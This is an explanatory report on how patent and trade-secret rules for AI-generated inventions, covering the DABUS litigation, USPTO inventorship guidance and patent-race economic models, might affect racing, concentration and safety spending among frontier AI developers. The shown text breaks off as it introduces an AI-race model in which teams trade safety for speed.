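# How intellectual property rules for AI-generated inventions could affect racing and safety spending among AI developers

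## What counts as an AI-generated invention, and what the law protects today

Patent law in most countries requires a human inventor, but AI systems now produce inventions with little human input. Lawyers have mostly debated, as a question of patent policy, whether anyone should have exclusive rights to such inventions. The answer also affects frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because they own the models that produce the inventions. If the law lets them own the inventions too, the best model becomes worth more. Otherwise, they may earn less from the inventions or keep them secret.

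Patent rules for AI inventions could affect three outcomes. The first is speed, or whether developers race, meaning that they develop faster than they would if they could bind each other to a common pace. The second is concentration, or how few organizations end up holding the most capable systems. The third is safety spending, which includes the money, computing power, staff and time a developer uses to make its systems less likely to cause harm. Nobody has measured any of these effects, so the evidence has to come from economic models, experiments, other industries and the conduct of AI companies. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing which inventions the law protects now and which it leaves open to copying.

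### Patents, secrets and conception

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from filing. In exchange, the owner must publicly explain the invention well enough for others in the field to reproduce it. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret. That protection has no fixed end, but it covers little beyond theft and broken confidences. A rival who works out the same thing independently, or by taking the product apart, may use it freely. Economists use the word appropriability for how much of an invention's value its maker can capture. Patents, secrecy and a head start all raise it, so a developer without a patent still captures some of the value.

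A patent applies only in the country that grants it. An applicant who wants protection in the United States, Japan and China must file in each, and each office applies its own law. The European Patent Office (EPO) examines one application on behalf of some forty states, but the resulting rights apply only within those states. A Japanese patent on an AI training method gives its owner no claim against a company that trains its models in Texas. A large market's rules still have some effect abroad, because foreign companies that sell there must respect its patents.

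To earn a patent, an invention must be new, of a kind that patents cover, and non-obvious (Europeans speak of an inventive step), which means that a skilled person in the field would not have found it obvious from what was already known. It must also have an inventor, which American courts determine by looking for conception. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) restates their definition of conception in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) as a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", formed in the inventor's mind. A general goal or research plan is not enough. The inventor needs a particular solution, clear enough that making a working version takes only ordinary skill.

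From here on, this report calls an invention AI-assisted if a human conceived it using AI as a tool, and AI-generated if an AI system produced it without a human forming the complete idea of it. Much real work falls near the line between the two. The law firm Nixon Peabody has tried to locate that line with two examples, reported in the Taiwanese news article *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (商傳媒, 2026). A researcher who gives an AI system gene data from particular cancer patients and tells it to find the genes that meet stated conditions has a fair claim to be the inventor. A researcher who asks it to find possible therapies in all existing cancer gene data does not, unless they then creatively select or test the results.

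### The Thaler cases

Almost all the case law comes from patent applications by Stephen Thaler, an American technologist. He built an AI system called DABUS and filed applications around the world that named it as the inventor of two things it had produced, a food container with a fractal shape and a beacon that flashes in an attention-getting pattern. The applications made a good test case because Thaler disclaimed so much human involvement. According to a statement reproduced in the EPO Boards of Appeal's *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026), DABUS had only general training in the field, had not been built for this problem or given special data for it, and itself identified what was new and important in the result.

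In August 2022 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patents, decided *Thaler v. Vidal*, the leading American ruling. The court upheld the patent office's refusal because the Patent Act uses "inventor" to mean a natural person, according to Justia's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) notes that the court did not decide whether a human who invents with AI's help can have a patent. The US Supreme Court then declined to take the case, according to Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*.

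The UK Supreme Court went further and addressed ownership in *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). Thaler had argued that whoever owns a machine owns what it invents, much as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The court rejected this because an invention is not tangible property that passes to the owner of the thing that made it. The judges said they were not deciding whether the law should protect machine-made advances.

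Japan's Intellectual Property High Court held in January 2025 that only inventions made by a natural person qualify for a patent at all. The country's Supreme Court made that ruling final on 4 March 2026 by dismissing Thaler's appeal, and SOFTIC (2026), a Japanese software-law centre, expects any change to come from legislation. Courts in South Korea, New Zealand and Australia also ruled against Thaler, though in Australia a first judge had agreed with him. South Africa, whose patent office does not examine applications in substance, issued a DABUS patent.

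China requires inventors to be natural persons, a position it reached without a Thaler ruling. The patent office's guidelines in force since January 2026, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025), define the inventor as a person who made a creative contribution to the substantive features of the invention. Applicants may not name an AI system on the form.

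There is a near-consensus worldwide that a machine cannot be an inventor, but courts disagree on the question that matters more to a company, which is whether it can patent something its AI system came up with. The German Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024) held that an applicant can and must name a natural person as inventor even when an AI system found the solution. According to Germany's summary for WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the human contribution must have substantially influenced the overall success, but its type and intensity are not decisive. A Swiss court applied a similar idea in June 2025 and accepted Thaler as the inventor because he had at least helped to supply data, trained the system, and recognised that the output was an invention.

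Those rulings differ widely from the American definition. American law requires that a person formed a complete idea of the invention in their mind, while German and Swiss law require that a person had enough influence on the result. An invention can fail the American test and pass the German and Swiss one, in which case it is AI-generated in the sense used here and a company can still patent it in Germany.

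### The American guidance of November 2025

In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told examiners to judge AI-assisted inventions with the *Pannu* factors, a three-part test that courts use to decide whether someone counts as a joint inventor. Among other things, the test requires a person's contribution to be significant when measured against the whole invention. The USPTO rescinded this guidance on 28 November 2025. It reasoned that the test determines whether several people are joint inventors, so it doesn't apply when one person works with an AI system, which is not a person and cannot be a joint inventor. In that case, examiners now consider only whether the person conceived the invention under the ordinary standard. The USPTO treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or a research database, even when they "generate ideas".

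Rich and Borella (2025), two patent attorneys, think the revision reflects a change of administration rather than a change in the law. Both sets of guidance apply the same court decisions, but the new one asks examiners to lean towards granting patents. The office's announcement, *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), links the revision to an executive order on American leadership in AI.

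It is unsettled whether a chemist who gives an AI system a general goal, receives a finished molecule, and fully understands it has conceived that molecule. The chemist had not conceived it when typing the prompt, because a general goal is not enough, but may have done so on reading the answer. The USPTO relies on older cases in which inventors could take ideas from other people and books and remain the inventor, which suggests that the chemist could too. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, read the guidance as requiring a human to form the definite idea of each claimed feature, and they warn against claiming structures that no human inventor ever understood. A chemist who has studied the molecule might meet even that requirement. The guidance does not bind judges, who have yet to rule on the office's approach.

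### Why applicants have reason to say "AI-assisted"

AI-assisted inventions remain patentable in every jurisdiction discussed here because a human conceived or substantially shaped them, and patentability has never depended on which tools the inventor used. The EPO Boards of Appeal's *Designation of inventor/DABUS II* (2021) states broadly that how someone made an invention apparently plays no role in whether it is patentable. But the right to the patent belongs to an inventor or to someone who takes over the inventor's rights, so if an application names no human inventor, nobody is entitled to the patent.

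An applicant with an AI-generated invention therefore gains a great deal by putting a human name on the form, and patent offices hardly check it. The EPO does not verify whether the named person is the inventor. Chinese examiners generally do not either, unless they have evidence that something is wrong. The USPTO presumes that the named inventors are the true ones. In Germany the applicant is responsible for naming the inventor truthfully, and the office in principle does not have to check.

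Thaler's last European case shows that disclosing an AI's role can lead to a patent application being refused. This time Thaler named himself on the form but attached a note saying that DABUS had conceived the container and that he was not an inventor under traditional criteria. The EPO refused the application because the note contradicted the form, and in February 2026 the appeal board agreed. A softer note, which said Thaler had "caused" DABUS to conceive the invention, also failed, although Germany's highest civil court had found nearly the same wording harmless. Thaler's final request named him as inventor without the explanation. The law firm CMS notes in *DABUS at the European Patent Office* that the board thought this would, on its face, fix the problem, but the request came too late in the proceedings. An applicant who had named himself from the start and not mentioned the AI would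 have met this requirement.

Thaler had argued years earlier that the rule would push applicants to hide the real origin of their inventions. The board replied in 2021 that the public has no right to know how an invention came about, and that it knew of no case unrelated to his that raised the issue. That may mean AI-generated inventions were rare then, or that nobody else had a reason to mention them. Either way, researchers cannot tell from patent records how many there are.

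Some rules limit this, mostly in the United States. Inventors there sign an oath, and a false one can be a crime. Litigation is the larger risk, because a defendant can demand the prompts and logs and argue that no human conceived what the patent covers. According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody cites *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* to warn that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate the entire patent, including the claims that humans did conceive. The firm suggests keeping an invention as a trade secret when it has no clear human inventor. The litigation risk applies only to patents that someone challenges, which tend to be the valuable ones. The human-inventor rule has little practical effect on the thousands that are never litigated.

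### Four kinds of output

Besides inventorship, patent law has rules on subject matter, which determine what kinds of things can be patented at all. These rules exclude some kinds of AI output far more often than others, so four kinds need separate treatment: inventions for other industries, improvements to AI itself, safety techniques and mathematical results.

Inventions for other industries are the simplest case. A new drug, alloy or food container is the kind of physical thing that patents have long covered, so the inventorship rule decides whether an AI-generated one can be patented. A change in that rule would have its largest direct effect here.

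Improvements to AI itself, such as a better training method or network design, are mostly software and mathematics, and they face another obstacle first. American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas. Since the Supreme Court's *Alice* decision of 2014, they have asked whether a claim amounts to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds something inventive beyond running that idea on an ordinary computer. Claims still fail this test. In September 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled that patent claims on calculating profitability were ineligible, reversing a lower court (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*). In November the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Federal Circuit's treatment of computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*).

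Applicants can overcome this obstacle. In September 2025, a USPTO appeals panel withdrew an abstract-idea rejection of a Google DeepMind application on training a model for new tasks while preserving its ability to do old ones, because the claimed method improved how the model itself works. AI-designed hardware, such as a chip or cooling system, does not face this obstacle.

Europe reaches a similar result by a different test. The European Patent Convention excludes computer programs "as such". In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court, in *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), brought Britain into line with the European Patent Office's interpretation of that exclusion. The applicant wanted a patent on a neural network that recommends music or video with a similar emotional effect. The judges held that a neural network is a computer program, whatever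 machine runs it, because it is a set of instructions for manipulating numbers. They also held that the exclusion did not apply, because the claim involved some hardware, and any hardware is enough. A second step then removes every feature that contributes nothing to the invention's technical character, and only the remaining features count towards novelty and inventive step. The judges sent the case back to the patent office to apply this step, which had not been used in Britain before, so it is too early to say how many AI patents will be granted.

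China's examiners also look at the claim as a whole and ask for technical means, a technical problem and a technical effect. An example in their guidelines suggests that routine machine learning may be hard to patent. An applicant trains a deep-learning model to count ships in images, but an earlier document describes the same steps for counting fruit on a tree. The application fails for lack of inventiveness because the training differs only in the objects being counted.

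The law has no separate category for safety techniques. A method for monitoring a model's behaviour falls under the rules for software, while a tamper-resistant chip is hardware and does not. Patent offices refuse some inventions on ethical grounds. For instance, the Chinese guidelines rule out a decision model for self-driving cars that chooses whom to hit by age and sex. Such clauses screen out harmful uses, but they give no extra protection to inventions that make AI systems safer, and they apply regardless of how dangerous the system that produced the invention was.

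Mathematical results get the least protection. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods as such from patents, and American courts treat formulas as abstract ideas. Anyone may use a theorem, whether a person or a machine proved it, though a specific technical application of it, such as in a signal processor, may be patentable. Copyright covers the wording of a proof but not the result. In the United States, it would not cover even the wording if an AI system wrote the proof alone, because courts require a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's copyright case in March 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

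Changing the inventorship rule alone would therefore matter most for drugs and materials, and much less for improvements to AI itself, which contribute most directly to a race between developers. The change would then affect racing largely by increasing the income a better model could earn from other industries. This is an inference from the rules, and it would be weaker if the American patent office keeps widening what counts as a technical improvement.

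### When everything becomes obvious

The non-obviousness test could block many of these patents without any new law, as Ryan Abbott, a law professor who also led Thaler's legal campaign, argued in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019). Examiners ask whether an invention would be obvious to an imaginary skilled person, whose abilities are supposed to match real practice in the field. Once researchers in a field routinely use AI that can invent, Abbott argues, the skilled person should become someone using such a system, and later perhaps the system itself. Anything that skilled person could readily find would then be obvious. As the systems improve, fewer inventions would pass the test, until almost none did.

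Naming a human inventor can help meet the inventorship rule but not the obviousness test, which depends on the invention and what came before it. A molecule that a standard AI system would have proposed on request is therefore obvious even if a chemist thought of it unaided.

One objection comes from AIPPI, the international patent lawyers' association, which resolved in 2021 that the skilled person remains a hypothetical human, who would use AI only if one could expect that of the average person in the field. Garg and Chagoya Cortés compare this with the American guidance, which does not address the question. The resolution limits the argument more than it rebuts it, since it accepts that the skilled person would use AI in any field where doing so has become ordinary. Under the American statute, the way an invention was made also cannot by itself defeat a patent. This rules out treating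 an invention as obvious merely because an AI found it, but it does not answer Abbott's question of what a skilled person with AI would have found.

Proof is the more serious problem. An examiner would have to show that a system available before the filing date would have reached the invention without a prompt that reveals the answer or training data that already contains it. There is no agreed method for showing this. The EPO's appeal board accepted in 2026 that inventions developed with AI can involve an inventive step.

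If examiners set the bar for patentability by the AI systems that ordinary researchers can use, a developer with a stronger unreleased model can still clear it, while rivals using public tools cannot. As the bar rose, patents would go increasingly to whoever had the best private model. Setting the bar by the best model anywhere would remove this advantage, but examiners have no access to unreleased models.

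### The rules to compare

Lawmakers have four broad choices.

1. Deny protection. Nobody may patent an AI-generated invention, and offices or courts actually look into how the invention arose. Japan's law is close to this on paper, but a serious version would need a duty to disclose the role of AI.
2. Keep the human-conception rule, as the United States does. A patent requires a person who formed the complete idea, the office takes the applicant's word for it, and doubts surface only in litigation.
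3. Grant protection openly. A company could apply as the owner or user of the system without pretending that an employee had the idea. AIPPI favoured this in a 2020 resolution, on condition that a person or company stands as applicant. German and Swiss law already get most of the way there by accepting a modest human contribution.
4. Grant a weaker or shorter right. The term could be a few years instead of twenty, or the owner could have a claim to payment but no power to stop others. China's utility model, a ten-year right with lighter examination, shows that a patent system can run two grades of protection side by side.

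None of the four would make a theorem patentable, and any of them could be combined with a tougher non-obviousness test. The economic case for and against each depends on what the inventing company would do with the reward.

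## What models of patent races predict when machines do the inventing

Since the late 1970s, economists have used models of patent races, in which the first firm to succeed takes most of the reward, to study how competing inventors respond when the reward grows. The classic models predate modern AI by decades, so applying them to AI developers extends them beyond their original use.

### The standard race

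Suppose that several firms are trying to make the same invention. The first to succeed gets a prize worth W, and the others get nothing. Firm i spends x_i per period, which buys it a success rate of h(x_i). A success rate of 2 means that the firm, working alone, could expect to wait half a period for the invention. Spending more raises the rate, with diminishing returns. All the firms stop spending once one of them succeeds, and they value future money less than present money, at a discount rate r. Firm i's expected gain is then:

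(W × h(x_i) − x_i) / (r + the sum of all firms' success rates)

The numerator is firm i's expected gain per period while the race lasts, which is its success rate times the prize, minus its spending. Dividing by the denominator turns that into a total. The higher the firms' combined success rate, the sooner the race ends and the less time firm i has to win.

In the first of these models, Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays its whole research budget at the start. An extra rival makes each firm spend less, because the firm's chance of winning falls while its cost stays the same. Lee and Wilde's 1980 reformulation, also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, lets firms pay as they go, giving the formula above. There, an extra rival makes each firm spend at a higher rate, because the race will probably end sooner and the firm will pay that rate for less time. In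 both models, the invention arrives earlier when more firms compete. AI developers have both kinds of cost. Money spent on a data centre is hard to recover, but a developer can stop paying for staff and rented computing power.

When firm 1 spends more, it increases the denominator of firm 2's fraction but not the numerator, which lowers firm 2's expected payoff. Firm 1 ignores this loss because it falls on a rival. Firm 2 does the same, so both spend more than they would if they could make a binding agreement on a common pace.

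In this report's own illustration, two identical firms compete, r is 0.1, and each firm's success rate h is the square root of its spending x, so a firm must quadruple its spending to double its success rate. If each firm chooses its best spending given the other's, their common success rate s solves 3s² − (W − 2r)s − Wr = 0. If they maximise their joint profit, s solves s² + rs − Wr/2 = 0.

| Case | Each firm's success rate | Expected wait, in periods |
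|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, prize of 10 | 3.37 | 0.15 |
| Two rivals, prize of 5 | 1.70 | 0.29 |
| Two firms maximising joint profit, prize of 10 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Halving the prize roughly halves each firm's success rate and doubles the wait. Racing changes the pace much more. Rivals competing for a prize of 10 reach it about five times as fast as they would at a pace they chose jointly, and together they can expect to spend about 3.4, against 0.66 at the joint pace. Each firm can expect to gain 3.27 by racing and 4.34 at the joint pace, so both would prefer to slow down. But if one firm keeps to the joint pace, a success rate of 0.66, the other does best by raising its own rate to 2.10, which lifts its expected gain to 5.80 and cuts the first firm's to 2.15. A promise to go slowly is therefore unreliable unless somebody can enforce it.

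A smaller prize is a weak substitute for such an agreement. A government relying on that alone would have to cut the prize from 10 to about 1.9 to bring two rivals down to a success rate of 0.66.

The square root affects the exact figures but not the direction. Vickers's 1985 doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, reviews this literature and shows that a larger prize raises each firm's effort in both Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's. Whether the race is too fast for society also depends on how much buyers gain from getting an invention early, which the firms' joint profit leaves out. In 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz compared a race much like Loury's with a social planner's choice and found that each firm may do too little research, while the number of firms may be too high or too low. Their model doesn't include anything like the catastrophe risk that makes speed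 dangerous in AI.

### When the loser gets something too

Winner-takes-all is a strong assumption, since rivals can often copy an invention. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) models a race in which the winner gets one payoff, each imitator gets a smaller one, and firms can adjust their spending over time. In this model, raising the winner's payoff speeds up every firm, while raising the imitators' payoff slows every firm down until the very end of the race. Firms therefore work fastest when patent protection is perfect, so that imitators get nothing.

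The loser's payoff from imitating can matter almost as much as the winner's payoff. In the example above, if the winner still collects 10 but the loser now collects 5, each firm's success rate falls from 3.37 to 1.79, which is close to the effect of halving the winner's prize. Much of the pressure to hurry comes from the gap between the two payoffs, and exclusive rights widen that gap by raising the winner's payoff and lowering the loser's.

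Reinganum found that firms do not stop research altogether when imitators earn as much as inventors, because no firm can be sure that a rival will succeed and give it something to copy.

The effect of adding rivals depends more on a model's assumptions. With perfect protection, Reinganum agrees with Lee and Wilde that each firm works harder when it has more competitors. When rivals can imitate the invention, the effect depends on how the firms then split the market. In one of Reinganum's examples, they split it equally, and adding firms makes each of them do less.

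Vickers found that effort rises towards the deadline in Reinganum's model because the model discounts research costs over time but not the prize, so the prize grows relative to the costs. When Vickers discounted both and removed the deadline, the solution under perfect protection became the same as Lee and Wilde's, with constant effort. A prediction that firms speed up as a deadline approaches would therefore depend on a technical assumption about discounting.

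### Leaders and followers

In all these models, a firm's past work has no effect on its present chances, so no firm can be ahead. This assumption fits frontier AI poorly, because developers build on their earlier AI models, data and computing capacity.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, modelled two firms that start at given distances from a finishing line and take turns moving, with no luck involved. The winner often proceeds as though it had no rival. A firm that is far enough ahead can credibly outdo anything the other might try, so the other gives up. Whether a firm is far enough ahead depends on each firm's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A firm can start behind and still scare off its rival if it values the prize much more.

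The prediction that the follower gives up depends on progress being certain. When Harris and Vickers add luck in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the follower keeps trying. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race.

Vickers' thesis gives numbers for a race in which two firms must each complete several research steps and the first to finish wins a prize V. The table shows a firm's success rate as a fraction of V.

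| Steps the firm has left | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

Firms in the model compete hardest when they are level and close to the end. When one firm has one step left and the other has two, the leader's effort is 0.378V and the follower's is 0.250V, and the leader wins about 80% of the time. If the follower draws level, both firms increase their effort to 0.667V. If the follower is instead two steps behind, the leader's effort falls to 0.170V.

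Because every figure is a fraction of the prize, V, doubling the prize doubles everyone's effort and leaves the odds of winning unchanged. In this model, stronger patents would speed up the race at every stage without favouring the leader. That no longer holds if the leader values the prize more than the follower, which is likely when the prize is ownership of inventions and the leader is better able to sell them.

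In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower drops out unless it can hope to become the favourite, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. Whether it can overtake the leader depends on the technology and on what the firms know about each other's progress.

AI developers run many races in a row, a case Vickers also studied, in a model where two firms bid for a series of better technologies. When the firms compete hard on price, the one with lower costs wins every round and its lead keeps growing. When they compete less fiercely and no single innovation is revolutionary, the firm that is behind wins the next round, so the lead changes hands. The effect of patents on concentration therefore depends partly on how hard developers compete for customers.

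### Two races instead of one

De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2023), in *AI-Generated Inventions*, use the term "invention machine" for AI software that invents on its own. They treat the machine and everything it produces as one "mega invention", in which building the machine costs a lot and each further invention costs very little. They do not discuss racing, but their description implies two patent races, one to build the machine and another to invent things with it.

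The first race is to build the machine. The prize is the income from selling access to it, plus the value of owning the inventions it makes before anyone else can. Patents on those inventions make owning them more valuable, which raises the reward for building the machine, even though the machine can invent without a reward.

How much this speeds developers up depends on how much of the prize comes from owning inventions. Suppose, in the two-firm example, that owning inventions accounts for 1 of the prize of 10, and that losing patent protection would halve that part. The prize would fall to 9.5, and each firm's success rate would fall only slightly, from 3.37 to 3.20. If owning inventions accounted for 8 of the 10, the prize would fall to 6 and the success rate to 2.03. A developer that mostly sells access to its models resembles the first case, and one that wants to own a portfolio of drugs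 and materials resembles the second.

In the second race, firms that already have a machine compete for each invention. Because inventing costs little, this is largely a race to file first. A developer whose model is a few months ahead could use that time to apply for patents on inventions its rivals' models cannot yet find. Those patents can turn a short lead into twenty years of exclusive rights, whereas without them the advantage lasts only as long as the developer can keep the inventions secret or stay ahead. This seems the most likely way for patents on AI-generated inventions to increase racing, because it makes even a brief lead valuable.

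AI can also push in the other direction by making patents lose their value sooner. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model firms that choose how ambitious to make their research, where each success earns a monopoly until somebody invents something better. AI helps a firm attempt more ambitious combinations of ideas, but it also helps the firm's rivals. Innovations arrive faster across the economy, so each monopoly lasts for less time. A twenty-year patent might, for example, lose most of its value in three years.

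Their model also predicts that fully automating research would end attempts at ambitious combinations. This follows from the assumed formula for AI's power in research, which multiplies by the share of tasks left to humans and so gives zero under full automation. The prediction is therefore a poor guide to AI-generated inventions. The predicted shortening of monopolies does not depend on that assumption.

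### Three reasons to grant patents anyway

De Rassenfosse and colleagues consider three traditional reasons for granting patents and ask whether each applies when inventing costs nothing.

The first is the incentive to invent. Machines don't need one, but someone has to pay to build them. If their inventions were unpatentable, developers might have too little reason to build the machines. If every invention were patentable, the reward could far exceed what was needed. On incentives alone, the authors consider the case uncertain because they don't think anyone can say which is closer to the truth. The answer depends on the cost of the machine and how much its owner could earn without patents.

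They find a stronger case for patents in commercialisation, the work of turning an invention into a product. A new molecule still needs safety trials and a factory, and no company wants to pay for them if anyone may copy the finished product. Their main evidence comes from inventions that the US government funded before 1980, when it usually kept ownership and licensed them non-exclusively. Companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25–30% of the patents where the government let a company keep ownership. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 then let universities and public research organisations patent such inventions and license them exclusively, and their patenting and licensing income rose.

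The comparison probably overstates the effect of exclusivity, since companies had most reason to keep ownership of inventions they already meant to sell. Even without the comparison, the logic still holds wherever development is expensive and copying is cheap. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that without some legal protection for AI-generated discoveries, investors have less reason to pay for expensive validation, and more ideas go unexplored.

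The third reason is technology transfer, the sale or licensing of an invention to a firm that can use it. The owner of a secret has to find buyers alone, because buyers cannot search for something they do not know exists. Buyers also want to see an idea before paying for it, and may not need to pay once they have seen it. A patent solves both problems by publishing the invention and protecting it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite research by Hegde and Luo, who found that licensing deals came sooner once the United States began publishing applications 18 months after filing instead of when it granted the patent. De Rassenfosse and colleagues expect technology transfer to matter more as some companies specialise in building invention machines and others in making products.

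They conclude with an "uneasy case" for allowing the patents. They concede in a note that their second and third reasons are much weaker for a company that both invents and sells, because it may earn enough from its own products. They also concede that patents limit competition and access, but they do not count the cost of racing. In the standard model, the same prize, W, gives a company a reason both to build an invention machine and to hurry, so a government cannot strengthen the incentive to build without also speeding up the race.

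### Cheap invention and the windfall

A later paper, *Patents after the Invention Machine* (de Rassenfosse, 2026), moves further from patents. It argues that the main problem is that AI makes candidate inventions cheap, rather than whether a machine can be an inventor. Patents then risk becoming windfalls that let their holders exclude others from things that would have appeared anyway, except in industries such as pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, where getting from the idea to the market remains expensive.

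Cuntz, Fink and Stamm (2024), economists at WIPO and the Swiss patent office, take a more cautious view of the same question in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*. They imagine that AI replaces human inventors entirely and that nobody can patent the results. Nothing would be lost if innovation required only ideas, since those would be free, but companies would still have to pay for equipment, trials and development, and AI systems can be expensive to run. The economists think total costs are unlikely to fall far enough to remove the need for some protection. They disagree with de Rassenfosse mainly about how common the expensive cases are, and both sides agree that protection should depend on cost.

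An excessive reward does more harm when firms race for it than when a single firm receives it. If only one company could build an invention machine, the excess would mostly move money from customers to that company. When several companies compete for the reward, they spend part of it trying to be first. In the two-firm example, doubling the prize from 5 to 10 raises the firms' combined expected spending from 1.7 to 3.4, so about a third of the extra prize is spent on the race.

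One speculative proposal separates the reward for development from the reward for inventing first. De Rassenfosse and colleagues imagine a world in which everyone knows, or could cheaply find out, every useful drug molecule, but testing one in people still costs millions. The government could then auction the right to develop each molecule, as it auctions radio frequencies. An advantage they do not mention is that being first to find a molecule would earn little, because bidders would pay the government for the exclusivity. The company that runs the trials would still have a protected market. However, the auction would only work for inventions that somebody had made public, and a developer with a better private model would have a strong reason to keep its inventions secret.

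A weaker patent for AI-generated inventions would also shrink the windfall. De Rassenfosse and colleagues doubt that it would work, because applicants would say that humans made their inventions. They note that after the American patent office decided in 2000 to give business-method applications an extra review, applicants rewrote theirs to avoid the category. International trade rules also require patents to last at least twenty years, so a shorter right would have to be something other than a patent.

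They suggest a voluntary version instead, in which an owner could have its machine certified as a reliable source of patentable inventions. Its later applications would then pass quickly, but the patents might be shorter or carry a duty to license on fair terms. The owner could still use the ordinary route for its best inventions. However, a developer racing to file may value speed more than a longer patent term. They also warn that certification could help owners build very large portfolios.

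### Protection that depends on human involvement

Döttling, Emery and Zhao (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection for AI-Generated Output*, model the rule that most countries have. When a firm invests in innovation, it decides how much to rely on AI and how much on human workers. The authority grants protection based on a noisy signal of how much human work went in, so it sometimes makes mistakes. Human involvement may also benefit society beyond the product, for instance through the skills and knowledge that people pass on.

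If protection is valuable and the rule requiring human involvement is strict enough, the rule can end the use of AI, because firms hire people to qualify. If AI becomes cheap enough, firms stop needing protection, and AI can make the intellectual property system obsolete. A government might then keep the rule, but only as a subsidy for human work. The outcome depends on the cost of AI, how noisy the signal is and how much society values human involvement.

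The paper also covers products that buyers prefer when humans make them, such as novels. Buyers who cannot tell whether a human made a product pay less for all such products, so intellectual property protection can serve as a certificate of human work. This matters less for patents, because quality probably counts for more than human involvement in patentable inventions, according to the Daniels School of Business summary *AI, Innovation, and the Fight Over Intellectual Property* (2026). As AI improves, firms may need patents less, and the patent system could become obsolete.

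The model concerns a firm's choice between people and machines, so using it to predict racing takes an extra step. A strict rule with an accurate signal of who invented what would shrink the prize for building an invention machine, because the machine's owner would have to choose between cheap inventions and protected ones. But patent offices mostly take the applicant's word about who invented what, so the signal today is close to useless, and the rule does little to shrink the prize except for patents valuable enough to end up in court.

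### When secrecy or a head start already secures the prize

Cuntz and colleagues cite surveys in which companies often rate a head start and secrecy above patents as ways to capture an invention's value, though the ratings vary widely between industries. W in the formula is the total that the winner can capture by any means, so the effect of patents on speed depends on how much they add to that total.

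Suppose patents raise the prize in the two-firm example to 10. If secrecy and a head start already secure 8, introducing patents raises each firm's success rate from 2.70 to 3.37 and cuts the expected wait from 0.19 to 0.15 periods. If secrecy and a head start secure only 2, each firm's success rate rises from 0.70 to 3.37 and the wait falls from 0.72 to 0.15 periods. A training method that a developer uses inside its own data centre is probably closer to the first case, while a drug, which a competitor can analyse and copy, is closer to the second.

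Whatever the legal source of the prize, a larger one still predicts a faster race, but for improvements to AI itself we can infer little about patents from this. The leader-and-follower results also hold, because they depend on the size of the gap between firms. Patents could narrow that gap, since a patent publishes what the leader has done and may help followers catch up, while secrecy keeps it wider. Harris and Vickers, like Grossman and Shapiro, found that firms work hardest when they are close.

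The prediction that more rivals make each firm work harder also weakens. Reinganum showed that this is certain only when patent protection is perfect, so the entry of another AI developer might speed up the existing ones or slow them down. The commercialisation argument is much weaker for a developer that uses its own inventions, though not for one that needs a drug company to pay for trials. The windfall argument becomes stronger, since a patent on something its owner could have kept secret gives the public little beyond disclosure.

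The standard model also ends the race when somebody wins, so it leaves out a way patents might slow developers down. A company that relies on a head start has to keep inventing to stay ahead, but a twenty-year patent would let it slow down. If AI developers hurry mainly because any lead disappears within months, longer-lasting rights would make winning more valuable but reduce the pressure to hurry afterward. These models do not show which effect is larger.

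## What models of AI races predict when speed competes with safety

In a standard patent race, hurrying costs money and lowers rivals' chances of winning, but does no other harm. In models of AI races, a developer that moves faster also has less time or fewer resources for safety, and if its system causes a catastrophe, its rivals and everyone else suffer too. A larger prize can therefore raise the risk of catastrophe as well as waste research spending. Economists and philosophers did not build these models to study patents, so each application to patent law below is an inference.

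### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the simplest model, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team that wins with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

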